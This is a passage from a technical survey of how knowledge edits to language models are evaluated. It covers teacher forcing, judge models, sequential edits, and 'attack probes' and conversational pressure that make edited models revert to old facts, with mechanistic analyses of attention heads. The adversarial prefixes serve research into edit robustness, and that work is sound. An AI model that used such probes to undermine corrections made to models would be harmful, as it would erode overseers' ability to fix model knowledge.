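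The amount of partial credit that teacher forcing gives also depends on the benchmark. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) drew 3,000 edits each from zsRE and CounterFact for *KLOD*, a fine-tuning editor that tries to preserve the probabilities of all other answers. Of the zsRE answers, 77.1% had more than one token, compared with 1.3% of the CounterFact answers. Under teacher forcing, the *unedited* Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% on zsRE and 0.9% on CounterFact. The 26.0% includes true answers that the model already knew and probably some partial credit. CounterFact allows almost no partial credit because so few of its answers have more than one token.

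Longer texts leave more room for error. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) used teacher forcing to search for 20-token passages that OLMo-7B might have memorised. Of 6,831 candidates, the model came close to reproducing only 634 (9.28%) in free generation, and reproduced 336 exactly. The free-generation test required a closer match than the teacher-forced search, so teacher forcing does not account for the whole drop. Match scores from the two tests were only moderately correlated (0.409), so one is a poor substitute for the other.

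### What the drop at the natural stop measures

When the model generates until it stops naturally, FT-M's score with bare prompts falls from 1.000 to 0.202, and WISE's falls from 0.700 to 0.046. In all these cases, the judge sees the same opening as before, followed by new text.

Yang and colleagues give three examples of such text. Asked about the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeats the name until the output ends. Another output answers a question about the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, with the right name, Mary Kom, but continues with a remark about boxing at the Olympics. A third starts correctly with "April 1st" but continues with the claim that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd".

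None of these is a reversion. The first model gives the new answer several times, and the third makes a new mistake. Users could reasonably complain about both, but the two failures need different repairs and are different evidence about whether the model still holds the old fact. Yang and colleagues do not count how often each kind occurs, so an evaluator cannot infer from the size of the drop how many edits reverted.

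A model can also return to its old answer in the text that editing evaluation cuts off. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) shows an output that first states the edited answer, then retracts it and answers from the original knowledge. If an evaluator cut this output after the new answer, it would count as a success. Evaluators therefore need to let the model stop naturally to find such cases, but doing so also captures many failures of another kind.

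Some of those failures may have little to do with editing. Llama-3-8b is a base model, trained to continue text, so it may run on after a bare question even without editing. The scores partly support this. The instruction lowers FT-M's score in every row where the output is cut to length, but raises it from 0.202 to 0.528 at the natural stop. The edits are no deeper than before, so the question-and-answer layout probably helped the model finish.

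The editing methods may also contribute to repetition. ROME's objective and FT-M's loss reward the tokens of the new answer but don't specify what should follow it. An edit that makes "Röntgen" very probable might well make the model repeat it.

A control would help separate these causes. The evaluator could take questions that the unedited model already answers correctly, use the same prompt and stop markers, and count how often the judge rejects an answer only because of its ending. Yang and colleagues do not report this control. Without it, the 47.6 points that ROME loses are an upper limit on the damage that editing does to the rest of the answer.

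False text after a correct answer also explains less about GRACE than Yang and colleagues suggest. They consider it the main reason GRACE and WISE collapse in real-world evaluation. This fits GRACE's results with bare prompts, where the score falls from 0.992 to 0.301 when the model generates until its natural stop. But real-world evaluation uses instructed prompts, and there GRACE scores 0.003 even when the output is cut to length, because its answers are wrong from the start. WISE has both problems.

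### What judge models get wrong

An LLM judge can accept "sasha and malia obama" as the names of Barack Obama's children even if the reference answer lists Malia first, whereas exact matching would reject it. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and report that it agreed better with human graders than exact matching did. It was also stricter than token matching on outputs of equal length, because it gave no credit for part of a name.

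However, the judge's verdict depends on its instructions. Yang and colleagues told theirs to reject any answer that contradicts the reference or repeats it, so the model that kept writing Röntgen's name failed. It would have passed under more lenient instructions, and FT-M's score of 0.202 might have been much higher. The instructions are less clear about the Mary Kom output, which contains the right name but adds a remark that answers some other question.

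In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) graded the same edits by teacher forcing, exact match and a judge. Most new answers in these datasets have fewer than five tokens, but common judging templates let the model write up to 512. They argue that this mismatch in length biases the judge.

The grade also depends on what the judge is shown. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a general study of judge models, describes a judge that flagged a faulty answer once it could also see the three passages accompanying the task. For model edits, the judge needs at least the new answer, because many edits are deliberately false and a judge relying on its own knowledge would mark "English" wrong for Danielle Darrieux. Yang and colleagues supply the new answer but not the old one, and ask only for "correct" or "incorrect", so their judge can reject a return to the old answer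 but can't report that the model reverted.

An evaluator who wants to count reversions could show the judge both answers and ask which of them the output gives, in what order, and which it ends on. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* offers a partial version of this, with scores from 0 to 5. Its judge writes a short reason before each score and gives the lower score when in doubt. The paper also compares the scores with human ratings. The output that retracted the edit got 0 for factuality, but an output that never mentioned the edit could presumably get 0 too, so the evaluator would still have to read the reasons to tell the two apart.

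### A thousand edits in a row

All the results so far come from single edits. Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another in the same model, using questions that all three unedited models had failed. The table averages their results over the three models, or two for MEND, which does not work with Llama-3-8b. The last column shows how well the edited models preserved their answers to unrelated questions.

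| Editor | Efficacy, editing evaluation | Efficacy, real-world evaluation | Unrelated questions, real-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.953 | 0.405 | 0.093 |
| WISE | 0.688 | 0.109 | 0.097 |
| GRACE | 0.385 | 0.018 | 1.000 |
| ROME | 0.069 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| MEMIT | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MEND | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In Yang and colleagues' results, the average real-world efficacy of the editors other than FT-M is below 3%. They report this average as 9.3%, but their results show that 9.3% includes FT-M.

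The choice of evaluation hardly matters here for ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which score close to zero even with teacher forcing. It matters a great deal for FT-M, which scores almost perfectly in editing evaluation but gets fewer than half of its edits right in real-world evaluation and loses most of the answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserves all of those answers, but almost none of its edits work.

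Applying edits one at a time is a harsh test for a batch editor like MEMIT. On Llama-3-8b, MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in a single batch and got sharply worse as the batches became smaller, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. But neither editor reached 30% for 1,000 edits at any batch size Yang and colleagues tried.

They also used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, retesting the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch scored well initially, but its scores fell as more edits were made, and later batches took hold less well from the start. Testing only straight after each edit would miss the decline in earlier batches, so an evaluator should test all the edits again at the end.

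### Teacher forcing in 2026

Researchers still use teacher forcing for their main results. Kwon and colleagues follow EasyEdit, a widely used model-editing library, and average token matches with partial credit. On this measure, their edited OLMo-2 model scored 0.830 for efficacy and 0.443 for paraphrase, 13.1 and 38.8 points lower than in their pairwise comparison. So teacher forcing can be stricter than the pairwise test, even though it can also inflate scores.

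Jeong and colleagues use the same library's protocol for their main scores, although they cite the warning from Yang and colleagues that it overstates success. They also test free generation on 500 CounterFact edits, after making 3,000 edits in Llama3-8B-Instruct. The model writes up to 32 tokens, and everything before the first full stop or line break must match the new answer, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. This rule does not use the length of the right answer, but it excludes anything the model writes in a second sentence, including a retraction.

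KLOD and two other fine-tuning editors scored between 99.6% and 99.8% on the edit prompts in this check, so free generation does not always make scores collapse. But CounterFact is an easy case, because its prompts are unfinished sentences that usually need one more word, and a full stop naturally follows. On reworded prompts, the same three editors scored between 48.0% and 56.4%.

AlphaEdit scored 66.6% on the edit prompts in free generation and 80.3% under teacher forcing on all 3,000 edits. Partial credit can explain almost none of this difference, because nearly every CounterFact answer is a single token. The smaller sample used for free generation may account for a few points. Most of the rest probably comes from outputs that begin with the new answer but add other words before the first full stop. Exact matching rejects these outputs even when the extra words are harmless.

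## Prompts that mention the old answer first

An edited model can give the new answer to a question but return to the old one when the prompt mentions it first. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) used ROME to edit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, changing its answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before the same words, it answered Joe Biden. Xie and colleagues introduced the term *superficial editing* for such cases and built two datasets to measure them, CF-a from CounterFact and ZsRE-a from zsRE.

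### Building the probes

A model can only return to an old answer that it once gave. Xie and colleagues therefore started with facts that the unedited model already knew, meaning that its output matched the recorded answer exactly when it always chose the most probable token. They then put one of three prefixes in front of a prompt from the original dataset and called the result an *attack probe*:

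- A summary of the old answer, up to three sentences long, from Wikipedia. One edit moves the headquarters of the CTV Television Network from Toronto to London. Its probe describes Toronto's population and its place in Ontario, then continues "The headquarter of CTV Television Network is located in".
- The old answer repeated. After an edit that changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to the BBC, the probe is the word "Apple" ten times, followed by "Tim Cook is employed by".
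- A question containing the old answer. After an edit that makes IBM the creator of Internet Explorer 10, the probe is "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft? Internet Explorer 10 was created by".

The language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generated the questions after being given a few examples. In one example, the Darrieux fact becomes "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?"

None of the three prefixes states the old fact. The summary of Toronto doesn't mention CTV, and the question about Microsoft leaves the answer open, so a model with a stable edit should still answer London, the BBC and IBM. A failure after the summary is more serious than one after the repeated word, because someone might paste a paragraph about Toronto before asking about a Canadian broadcaster, but hardly anyone would type "Apple" ten times. All three prefixes also contain the old answer, which a follow-up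 doubt or an ordinary dialogue may not.

Xie and colleagues use two measures. Let $a$ be the prefix, $p$ the prompt, $a \oplus p$ the two joined together, and $f'$ the edited model's output:

$$\text{OM} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f'(a \oplus p) = o\big]$$

$$\text{OP} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\big[P'(o \mid a \oplus p) > P'(o^* \mid a \oplus p)\big]$$

OM is the share of probes on which the model outputs the old answer, so it measures reversion directly. OP is the share on which the old answer is more probable than the new one, whatever the model outputs. The model may also give a third answer, so an OM of 35% doesn't mean that it gave the new answer on the other 65% of probes.

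### Results for seven editors

The next table shows the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on CF-a with the encyclopedia prefix, next to the standard scores for the same edits. FT is fine-tuning, r-ROME is a repaired version of ROME meant to keep working through many edits in a row, and PMET is a locate-then-edit method related to MEMIT. All values are percentages.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | OM | OP |
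|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 100 | 80.51 | 52.37 | 49.45 | 51.65 |
| MEND | 98.31 | 65.25 | 47.63 | 35.16 | 39.56 |
| ROME | 100 | 94.92 | 85.08 | 54.95 | 58.24 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 94.07 | 86.10 | 52.75 | 54.95 |
| PMET | 94.92 | 85.59 | 90.00 | 70.33 | 72.43 |
| r-ROME | 96.61 | 92.37 | 86.78 | 54.95 | 57.14 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 83.90 | 88.98 | 72.53 | 73.62 |

(The efficacy formula printed in the paper has the old and new answers the wrong way round. Under that formula, a score of 100 would mean that every edit had failed, so the scores must come from the usual definition.)

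Efficacy does not predict how often an edited model returns to the old answer under the prefix. AlphaEdit succeeds on every edit prompt but returns to the old answer on 72.5% of the probes. MEND's efficacy is almost as high, at 98.3%, but it reverts on only 35.2%. The paraphrase score is no better a predictor, since MEND has the lowest of the seven methods but reverts about half as often as AlphaEdit.

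MEND has the lowest reversion rate but also the lowest neighbourhood score, and FT is second-lowest on both, so a low reversion rate alone does not make MEND the best editor. Both editors seem to strengthen the new answer enough to override the prefix, but they also make the model give that answer for subjects that nobody edited. AlphaEdit and PMET leave the answers for neighbouring subjects unchanged far more often, but their edited models revert to the old answer more easily.

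The percentages are consistent with a test of 91 probes on 59 edits. If that is the test's size, AlphaEdit reverted on 66 probes, two more than PMET, and MEND reverted on 32.

The other two prefixes give the following results for the same model and dataset.

| Editor | Efficacy (repetition) | OM | OP | Efficacy (question) | OM | OP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 100 | 30.68 | 35.98 | 100 | 29.07 | 31.40 |
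| MEND | 100 | 34.47 | 38.36 | 100 | 33.73 | 38.37 |
| ROME | 100 | 61.74 | 64.02 | 100 | 38.37 | 38.37 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 40.15 | 42.42 | 100 | 37.21 | 37.21 |
| PMET | 99.50 | 66.67 | 71.97 | 96.67 | 39.29 | 41.67 |
| r-ROME | 99.01 | 64.39 | 68.18 | 98.33 | 40.48 | 40.48 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 68.18 | 71.97 | 100 | 34.52 | 35.71 |

The differences between editors are much the same with repetition as with the encyclopedia summary, except that MEMIT does better. With the question, all seven editors fall between 29% and 41%, and models edited with AlphaEdit revert to the old answer less often than those edited with ROME or MEMIT.

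### Other models and zsRE

Xie and colleagues repeated the tests on two sizes of another open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and on ZsRE-a. The table gives OM with the encyclopedia prefix for the five remaining combinations. There are no MEND results for the 14B model.

| Editor | Qwen 7B, CF-a | Qwen 14B, CF-a | LLaMA3, ZsRE-a | Qwen 7B, ZsRE-a | Qwen 14B, ZsRE-a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
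| FT | 53.57 | 45.24 | 67.61 | 49.12 | 36.36 |
| MEND | 41.67 | – | 47.89 | 47.37 | – |
| ROME | 55.95 | 59.52 | 33.80 | 39.47 | 40.91 |
| MEMIT | 34.52 | 74.21 | 43.66 | 52.63 | 31.82 |
| PMET | 47.62 | 75.79 | 38.03 | 36.84 | 27.27 |
| r-ROME | 57.14 | 54.76 | 38.03 | 36.84 | 36.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.57 | 72.62 | 43.66 | 40.35 | 27.27 |

Every editor reverts on more than a quarter of the probes for every model and dataset in the table, but the ranking of the editors varies considerably. For Qwen 14B on CF-a, AlphaEdit and PMET again have among the highest reversion rates, level with MEMIT. For Qwen 7B on CF-a, r-ROME and ROME revert more often than AlphaEdit and PMET. On ZsRE-a, FT reverts most often for LLaMA3 and MEMIT does for Qwen 7B, while AlphaEdit and PMET have the lowest rates for Qwen 14B.

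The last column also shows how much the choice between OM and OP can matter. AlphaEdit looks like one of the most stable editors there by OM, at 27.27%, but its OP is 90.91%. MEMIT's OP is even higher, at 95.45%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 22 probes, which would mean that the model edited with AlphaEdit output the old answer on 6 probes but gave it a higher probability than the new one on 20. The models must often have produced something other than the exact old answer even when it was more probable than the new one, perhaps because many zsRE answers are several tokens long and can be worded differently.

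### How the selection affects the rates

CF-a and ZsRE-a contain only probes that had already made an edited model give the old answer. Xie and colleagues edited each fact with ROME, ran the probes on the edited model, and kept those that had this effect. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the three collections. CF-a has 323 probes with the encyclopedia prefix, 484 with repetition and 204 with the question. ZsRE-a has 133, 214 and 122, respectively.

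The rates in the tables therefore describe susceptible cases, not the share of all edits that revert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator tries 1,000 probes. ROME reverts on 60, MEMIT on 50 and MEND on 40, with some overlap, and the evaluator keeps the 100 probes on which at least one method reverts. ROME's reversion rate is 60% on those 100 probes but 6% on the original 1,000. Xie and colleagues report the size of the final sets but not how many probes they tried, so readers cannot calculate ROME's rate on ordinary edits from the published 55%.

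The filter also sets a minimum for the average OM rate of the three editors used in it. Each probe it kept had made at least one of them revert, so if a second run gives the same outputs, their OM rates on a given model must add up to at least 100%, and their average must be at least a third, however good the editors are. ROME, MEMIT and MEND average 47.6% on LLaMA3 with the encyclopedia prefix, and a good part of that is due to the filter.

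Because of the filter, scores also can't be compared between prefixes. MEMIT's 52.75% after a summary and 37.21% after a question come from different sets of probes, each selected using its own prefix. The number of probes that passed the filter is more informative. If Xie and colleagues tried all three prefixes on the same facts, as their description suggests, repetition caused reversion most often and the question least often on both datasets.

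AlphaEdit and PMET took no part in the selection, so no such minimum applies to them and both could have scored zero. They nevertheless revert more than any other editor on LLaMA3 with the encyclopedia prefix. The selection cannot explain this, because it raises other editors' rates. Their similarity in method to MEMIT could explain rates close to its 52.75%, since a probe that makes MEMIT revert would probably make them revert too, but their rates are 18 to 20 points higher. Selection may well account for r-ROME's result, because r-ROME is nearly the same method as ROME and the two have the same OM.

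PMET's lead needs a small correction. Its efficacy was 94.92%, so about 3 of its 59 edits failed even without a prefix, and a return to the old answer in those cases counts as an ordinary failed edit. All of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded without a prefix, so its 72.53% needs no correction.

### Following the old answer through the layers

Xie and colleagues also tried to find out where in the model the old answer comes back. At each token, a model keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*. In each layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens to this vector, and an MLP, the kind of block that ROME and MEMIT edit, adds a transformation of what is already there. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every possible next token.

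The *logit lens* applies this last step early. It takes a vector $x$ from anywhere inside the model and decodes it as though it were the final one:

$$P_{LL}(t \mid x) = \text{softmax}(W_U x)_t$$

If $P_{LL}$ is high for "Toronto" at layer 27, the vector at that layer already points towards that answer. The method is popular because it often gives sensible results, but Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Competition of Mechanisms* that it can fail to reflect what affects the model's output, especially in early layers.

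To test for cause and effect, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model once on the edit prompt alone and once on the probe. They then repeated the first run, replacing the vector at one token and one layer with its counterpart from the second run. The replacement affected the answer at two positions. It made the new answer less probable when done at the subject's last token in an early layer. In later layers, replacing the vector at the prompt's last token was enough to put the old answer ahead of the new one.

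The second result is partly guaranteed by the setup, because the model computes its answer from the final layer's vector at the last token, and swapping that vector has to reproduce the output for the probe. The useful finding is the layer at which the effect begins. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) adds that a vector from layer $N$ also contains the results of all earlier layers. A swap that changes the answer therefore shows that the difference is present by that layer, but not that the layer produced it.

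**Early layers.** Xie and colleagues propose that the prefix stops the edit from taking full effect at the subject's last token. They decoded the model's hidden state at that token with the logit lens and computed $-\log P_{LL}(o^*)$, which is higher when the new answer is less probable. In LLaMA3, adding the prefix raised this value in roughly layers 5 to 15. The old answer still ranked below the new one in those layers, so the prefix seems to weaken the new answer at this token without bringing back the old one.

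This fits how locate-then-edit methods work. Text before the subject can change the key that triggers the edit, and a paragraph about Toronto may move the key far enough for the edited matrix to return only a weak version of "London". The evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence for the other half of the explanation, because it relies on the logit lens in the layers where the lens is least reliable. However, the swaps at the same token independently support this step.

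The second half of the explanation is that certain attention modules in late layers bring the old answer to the end of the prompt. Xie and colleagues decoded the input and output of each module and found that the MLPs always lowered the probability of the old answer, while a few late attention modules, such as the one in layer 27 of LLaMA3, raised it sharply. When they set the output of these attention modules to zero while the model processed the probe and then repeated the swap at the last token, the old answer no longer overtook the new one.

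An attention module has many *heads* that work in parallel, each with its own output matrix. Xie and colleagues decoded each head's output, picked the heads in which the old answer had a probability above 0.1, and set those to zero. The table gives the average probability of each answer on the probes, in per cent.

| Model | Editor | Old answer, before | Old answer, after | New answer, before | New answer, after |
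|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | ROME | 57.17 | 35.58 | 16.49 | 20.71 |
| LLaMA3 8B | MEMIT | 56.90 | 37.36 | 15.68 | 18.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 57.83 | 36.52 | 11.84 | 17.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 57.54 | 32.40 | 12.21 | 26.08 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ROME | 55.71 | 39.99 | 13.99 | 21.40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MEMIT | 55.03 | 37.25 | 13.79 | 22.24 |

The old answer loses between 16 and 25 points but stays ahead on average in every row. In LLaMA3, a few heads account for most of the drop, since ROME still shows a drop of 19.6 points with a stricter cut-off of 0.3. In Qwen 14B, the stricter cut-off reduces the drop from 15.7 points to 5.6, so the effect is spread over many weaker heads.

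The experiment shows that these heads contribute to the old answer's probability. This is expected, because Xie and colleagues chose them for writing the old answer. The rise in the new answer's probability doesn't show that the edit recovers, because any probability the old answer loses must go to other tokens. For ROME in LLaMA3, the new answer received 4.2 of the 21.6 points the old answer lost, but a share proportional to its probability among the other tokens would have been about 8. The new answer received more than its proportional share for both editors in Qwen 14B and for MEMIT in Qwen 7B, which is better evidence that the heads had been suppressing it.

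Xie and colleagues do not compare these heads with the same number of heads chosen at random, so some of the drop may come from general disruption. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zeroing tends to push a model further from its normal state than swapping does. The table could also understate the late heads' contribution, because other heads sometimes step in when researchers disable one. In the work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70% of the loss.

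### Directions inside a head

The last experiment looks inside individual heads. Singular value decomposition splits a head's output matrix $W$ into simple parts, each with an input direction $v_i$, a strength $\sigma_i$ and an output direction $u_i$, called a left singular vector. For an input $x$, the head's output is then a weighted sum of the output directions:

$$Wx = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \sigma_i v_i^\top x$$

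The directions $u_i$ are fixed, and the prompt determines only the weights $\lambda_i$. Xie and colleagues set one weight at a time to zero, measured how much the decoded probability of the old answer fell, and ranked the directions by this drop. They then decoded the sum of only the top 5% of directions. In head 20 of layer 27 in LLaMA3, edited with ROME, the old answer was among the first five tokens in 64.4% of cases and the new answer in 4.6%. In the head where this worked least well, the corresponding figures were 6.1% and 0%.

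Comparing these two figures is not a fair test of whether the head favors the old answer. The directions were the ones that raised the old answer most, so they would likely decode to it anyway. A fairer test would rank the directions again by how much they raise the *new* answer and check how often the top-ranked ones decode to it.

Removing the directions while the model runs is more informative. In LLaMA3 with ROME, removing the top 5% lowered the old answer from 61.4% to 52.8% and raised the new answer from 16.1% to 20.5%. Removing the top 20% brought the old answer down to 43.4% and the new answer up to 25.1%. Across the three models and both editors, removing the top 5% lowered the old answer by 4.6 to 8.8 percentage points. A small part of each head's output has a measurable effect, but it accounts for only a fraction of the old answer's lead.

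### Recalled from the weights or copied from the prompt

Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads and directions contain the original knowledge. But every probe includes the old answer as text, so a head that merely copied "Toronto" from the prefix would pass all of their tests. It would write "Toronto" at the last token, zeroing it would make "Toronto" less probable, and its output matrix would need a direction that decodes to "Toronto". Such a direction shows that the head can write the word, but not that it stores the location of CTV's headquarters.

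Even unedited models often copy answers from the prompt. Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". On 96% of 10,000 examples, the model gave the false answer from the prompt a higher probability than the true one it had learned. Attention wrote most of the information about both answers to the last token. Unlike the attack probes, these prompts state the false fact outright, and GPT-2 small has only 117 million parameters. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the larger ones gave their memorised answer more often. The 96% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often LLaMA3 copies from a summary of Toronto.

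Yu and colleagues could tell recall from copying because the two led to different answers. For example, their prompts stated that the capital of Poland is London, while the models had memorised Warsaw. In Pythia-1.4b, they found one head that promoted the memorised city and another that promoted the city in the prompt. Reversing and weakening the first head's output raised the rate of answers from the prompt to 88% and cut memorised answers to 4%. In an attack probe, the memorised answer and the answer in the prompt are both "Toronto", so this method cannot separate recall from copying. Even where the answers differ, *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) describes a disagreement over whether the heads that favour the true answer suppress statements that conflict with what the model memorised or suppress copying of any kind.

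Some of Xie and colleagues' evidence favours recall. They trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct to stop giving information about certain subjects, then searched for strings that made it answer again. The strings did not have to include the answer, although the search could have found parts of it. Late heads were active here too, and removing the top 10% of their directions lowered the probability of the original answer from 54.0% to 29.0%. The sample was small, with 50 prompts about 26 subjects.

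An experiment without a prefix gives stronger evidence that the old answer survives. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used CounterFact edits to train a single mask that sets selected entries of the edited weight matrix to zero. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights. They then applied the mask to edits outside its training set, made with ROME and MEMIT in three models. Removing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the matrix made the old answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, and in 60% to 78% the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model. The mask cannot have learned the old answers for these edits, and the prompts did not contain them, so the information must still have been in the remaining weights. This is more direct evidence against displacement than the mismatch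 between causal tracing and edit success that Hase and colleagues found.

Late attention may pass on whichever answer is strongest earlier in the prompt, rather than store the old fact itself. Holmov and colleagues argue that late attention also makes edits succeed, because the edited matrix produces an unusually strong signal that later attention layers pick up. When they kept the mask in place during ROME editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) likewise found that middle and late attention layers carry most of the shift towards the new answer. On the edit prompt alone, the strongest answer is the new one, which comes from the edited layer. After a prefix, the edit's signal is weaker, and the old answer is available from both the original weights and the text.

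An evaluator can test whether the old answer comes from the prompt or from the model's weights by changing the prefix. Suppose the edited model often places CTV's headquarters in Toronto, the old answer, after a summary of Toronto. If a summary of Montreal makes it answer Montreal about as often, the model is mostly copying from the prompt. If the Montreal summary makes it answer Toronto, the old fact is coming from the weights.

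## Ordinary context, follow-up doubt and scrutiny

Users rarely ask a model a question in isolation. They have often mentioned a related topic first, pasted in an article or doubted the previous answer. Several groups have built probes that imitate such use, ranging from one sentence before the question to a debate over several turns. Unlike Xie and colleagues, they did not select individual prompts for having already caused a reversion, so their rates are closer to what an ordinary edit would show.

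### A related sentence before the question

One CounterFact edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. A user might well mention FIBA, which governs international basketball, just before asking about him. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHED, a benchmark of such cases.

The words for each record came from the entities that Wikidata links directly to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. This gave over four million words for 21,782 records, but many were very general, such as "English", which appeared 10,664 times. Rare words had a much larger effect than common ones. MEMIT succeeded on 90.9% of edits without a prefix, 88.0% after sentences with common words linked to the old answer, and 72.7% after sentences with rare ones.

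Park and colleagues compared six methods of choosing words and kept the one that lowered success most for words linked to the old answer. This method takes the ten rarest words and keeps the five closest in meaning to the entity. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each chosen word. CHED is therefore harder than a random conversation, though Park and colleagues selected a general rule for choosing words, not individual prompts.

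The table shows success rates after 1,000 edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An edit succeeds if the model's output, up to 50 tokens long, contains the new answer but not the old one. JEEP and EMMET are locate-then-edit methods related to MEMIT, and CoRE is Park and colleagues' editor.

| Editor | No prefix | Word linked to subject | Word linked to old answer | Word linked to new answer | Old answer itself | New answer itself |
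|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.0 | 0.4 | 40.1 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 82.2 | 72.7 | 88.0 | 46.4 | 93.6 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 65.7 | 57.6 | 76.3 | 36.0 | 85.2 |
| JEEP | 73.5 | 65.2 | 56.0 | 72.1 | 35.9 | 82.3 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 93.4 | 78.0 | 95.3 |
| FT-M | 73.7 | 67.1 | 63.7 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 89.0 | 83.1 | 93.2 | 55.4 | 95.1 |

The unedited model passes 40.1% of the time when the sentence contains the new answer, presumably by copying it, so the last column is weak evidence about the edits. In the column for the old answer, the scoring rule makes the scores too low. After a sentence about basketball, for example, a model that names soccer but mentions basketball again within 50 tokens fails, even if it never changes its answer. MEMIT's drop of 44.5 points therefore includes harmless mentions as well as reversions.

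EMMET and FT-M lose the least when the sentence before the question contains the old answer, but both badly damage the model. On five tests of general ability, the unedited model averages 49.9, compared with 16.6 after FT-M and 7.4 after EMMET. FT-M's output is also extremely repetitive, and a model that keeps repeating the new answer passes easily whatever comes before the question. CoRE keeps the average at 47.6. It replaces MEMIT's random texts with prefixes made from the subject and the two answers, and penalises differences between the hidden states that these prefixes produce.

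Park and colleagues also tested whether the failures are caused by the linked words or by any preceding text. In this test they counted success within the first ten tokens, so the rates are not comparable with those above. The table shows MEMIT's success rates with sentences about the old answer, both as plain text and as a user's chat message.

| Text before the question | Plain text | User's message |
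|---|---|---|
| CHED sentence | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Same, with a random word in place of the linked one | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Random context | 92.4 | 87.4 |

In a chat, the linked word lowers the score by 11.3 points. In plain text it lowers the score by only 1.7 points, less than the difference between the random-word sentences and random contexts. Park and colleagues conclude that the choice of word has the larger effect, but these results support that only for the chat format. They suggest that chat training makes models attend more closely to what a user says.

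If an edit fails on CHED but holds when the context is a random sentence, the failure shows that a related topic can weaken the edit. To learn whether the old fact came back, the evaluator also has to count the outputs that give the old answer.

*SUIT* (2025), which proposes another locate-then-edit method, reports average CHED scores of 74.5 for MEMIT, 91.0 for AlphaEdit and 93.7 for its own editor. AlphaEdit still scores 88.6 when the sentence contains the old answer, much higher than its score on Xie and colleagues' preselected probes. MEMIT scores 73.6 on the same type of sentence in *SUIT* but 46.4 in Park and colleagues' results, so the two studies probably differ in their set-up or scoring.

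### Passages and conversations

An edited model has more chances to revert to the old fact in a longer conversation. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) made 50 counterfactual edits in Llama-2-7B-chat with MEMIT, one at a time, and checked that each had succeeded. GPT-4 then played a user who chatted with the edited model for up to five turns, and human annotators read the transcripts.

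In 38% of the dialogues, the model first gave the new answer and later returned to the old one. In another 22%, it took back the new answer without settling on either. Annotators found obvious falsehoods in 78% of the dialogues. In one dialogue, the edit had changed the author of *Misery* to Richard Dawkins. The model correctly described Dawkins as a biologist and then gave confused answers about who wrote the book.

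These dialogues represent a user who discusses a topic at some length, but GPT-4 pressed the model harder than most users would. It was instructed to find out whether the model was confused, ask questions that would create a conflict, and finish by asking which of the two answers was right. The old answer could therefore appear in the conversation before the model returned to it. The sample is also small (38% is 19 of 50 dialogues), so sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 26% and 52%.

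Ma and colleagues show one dialogue in which the unedited model kept to the true answer. A proper control would question the unedited model about all 50 facts in the same way and count how often it abandons a correct answer. Without this control, the 38% figure shows that edits can fail in conversation, but not how much of the failure is due to editing.

Their larger experiment uses fixed prompts and 2,000 CounterFact records. Each question follows either a passage of about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia article, with the old answer removed, or a dialogue between a user and an assistant based on the article. The question is the edit prompt, the edit prompt with a pronoun in place of the subject's name, or a fill-in-the-blank sentence.

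The next table gives results for Llama-2-7B-chat. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of outputs with the new answer, and the second is the percentage with the old one. SERAC stores edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide when a question concerns one of them. IKE leaves the model unchanged and puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt.

| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | IKE | SERAC |
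|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 99.9 / – | 99.9 / – | 99.7 / – | 100.0 / – |
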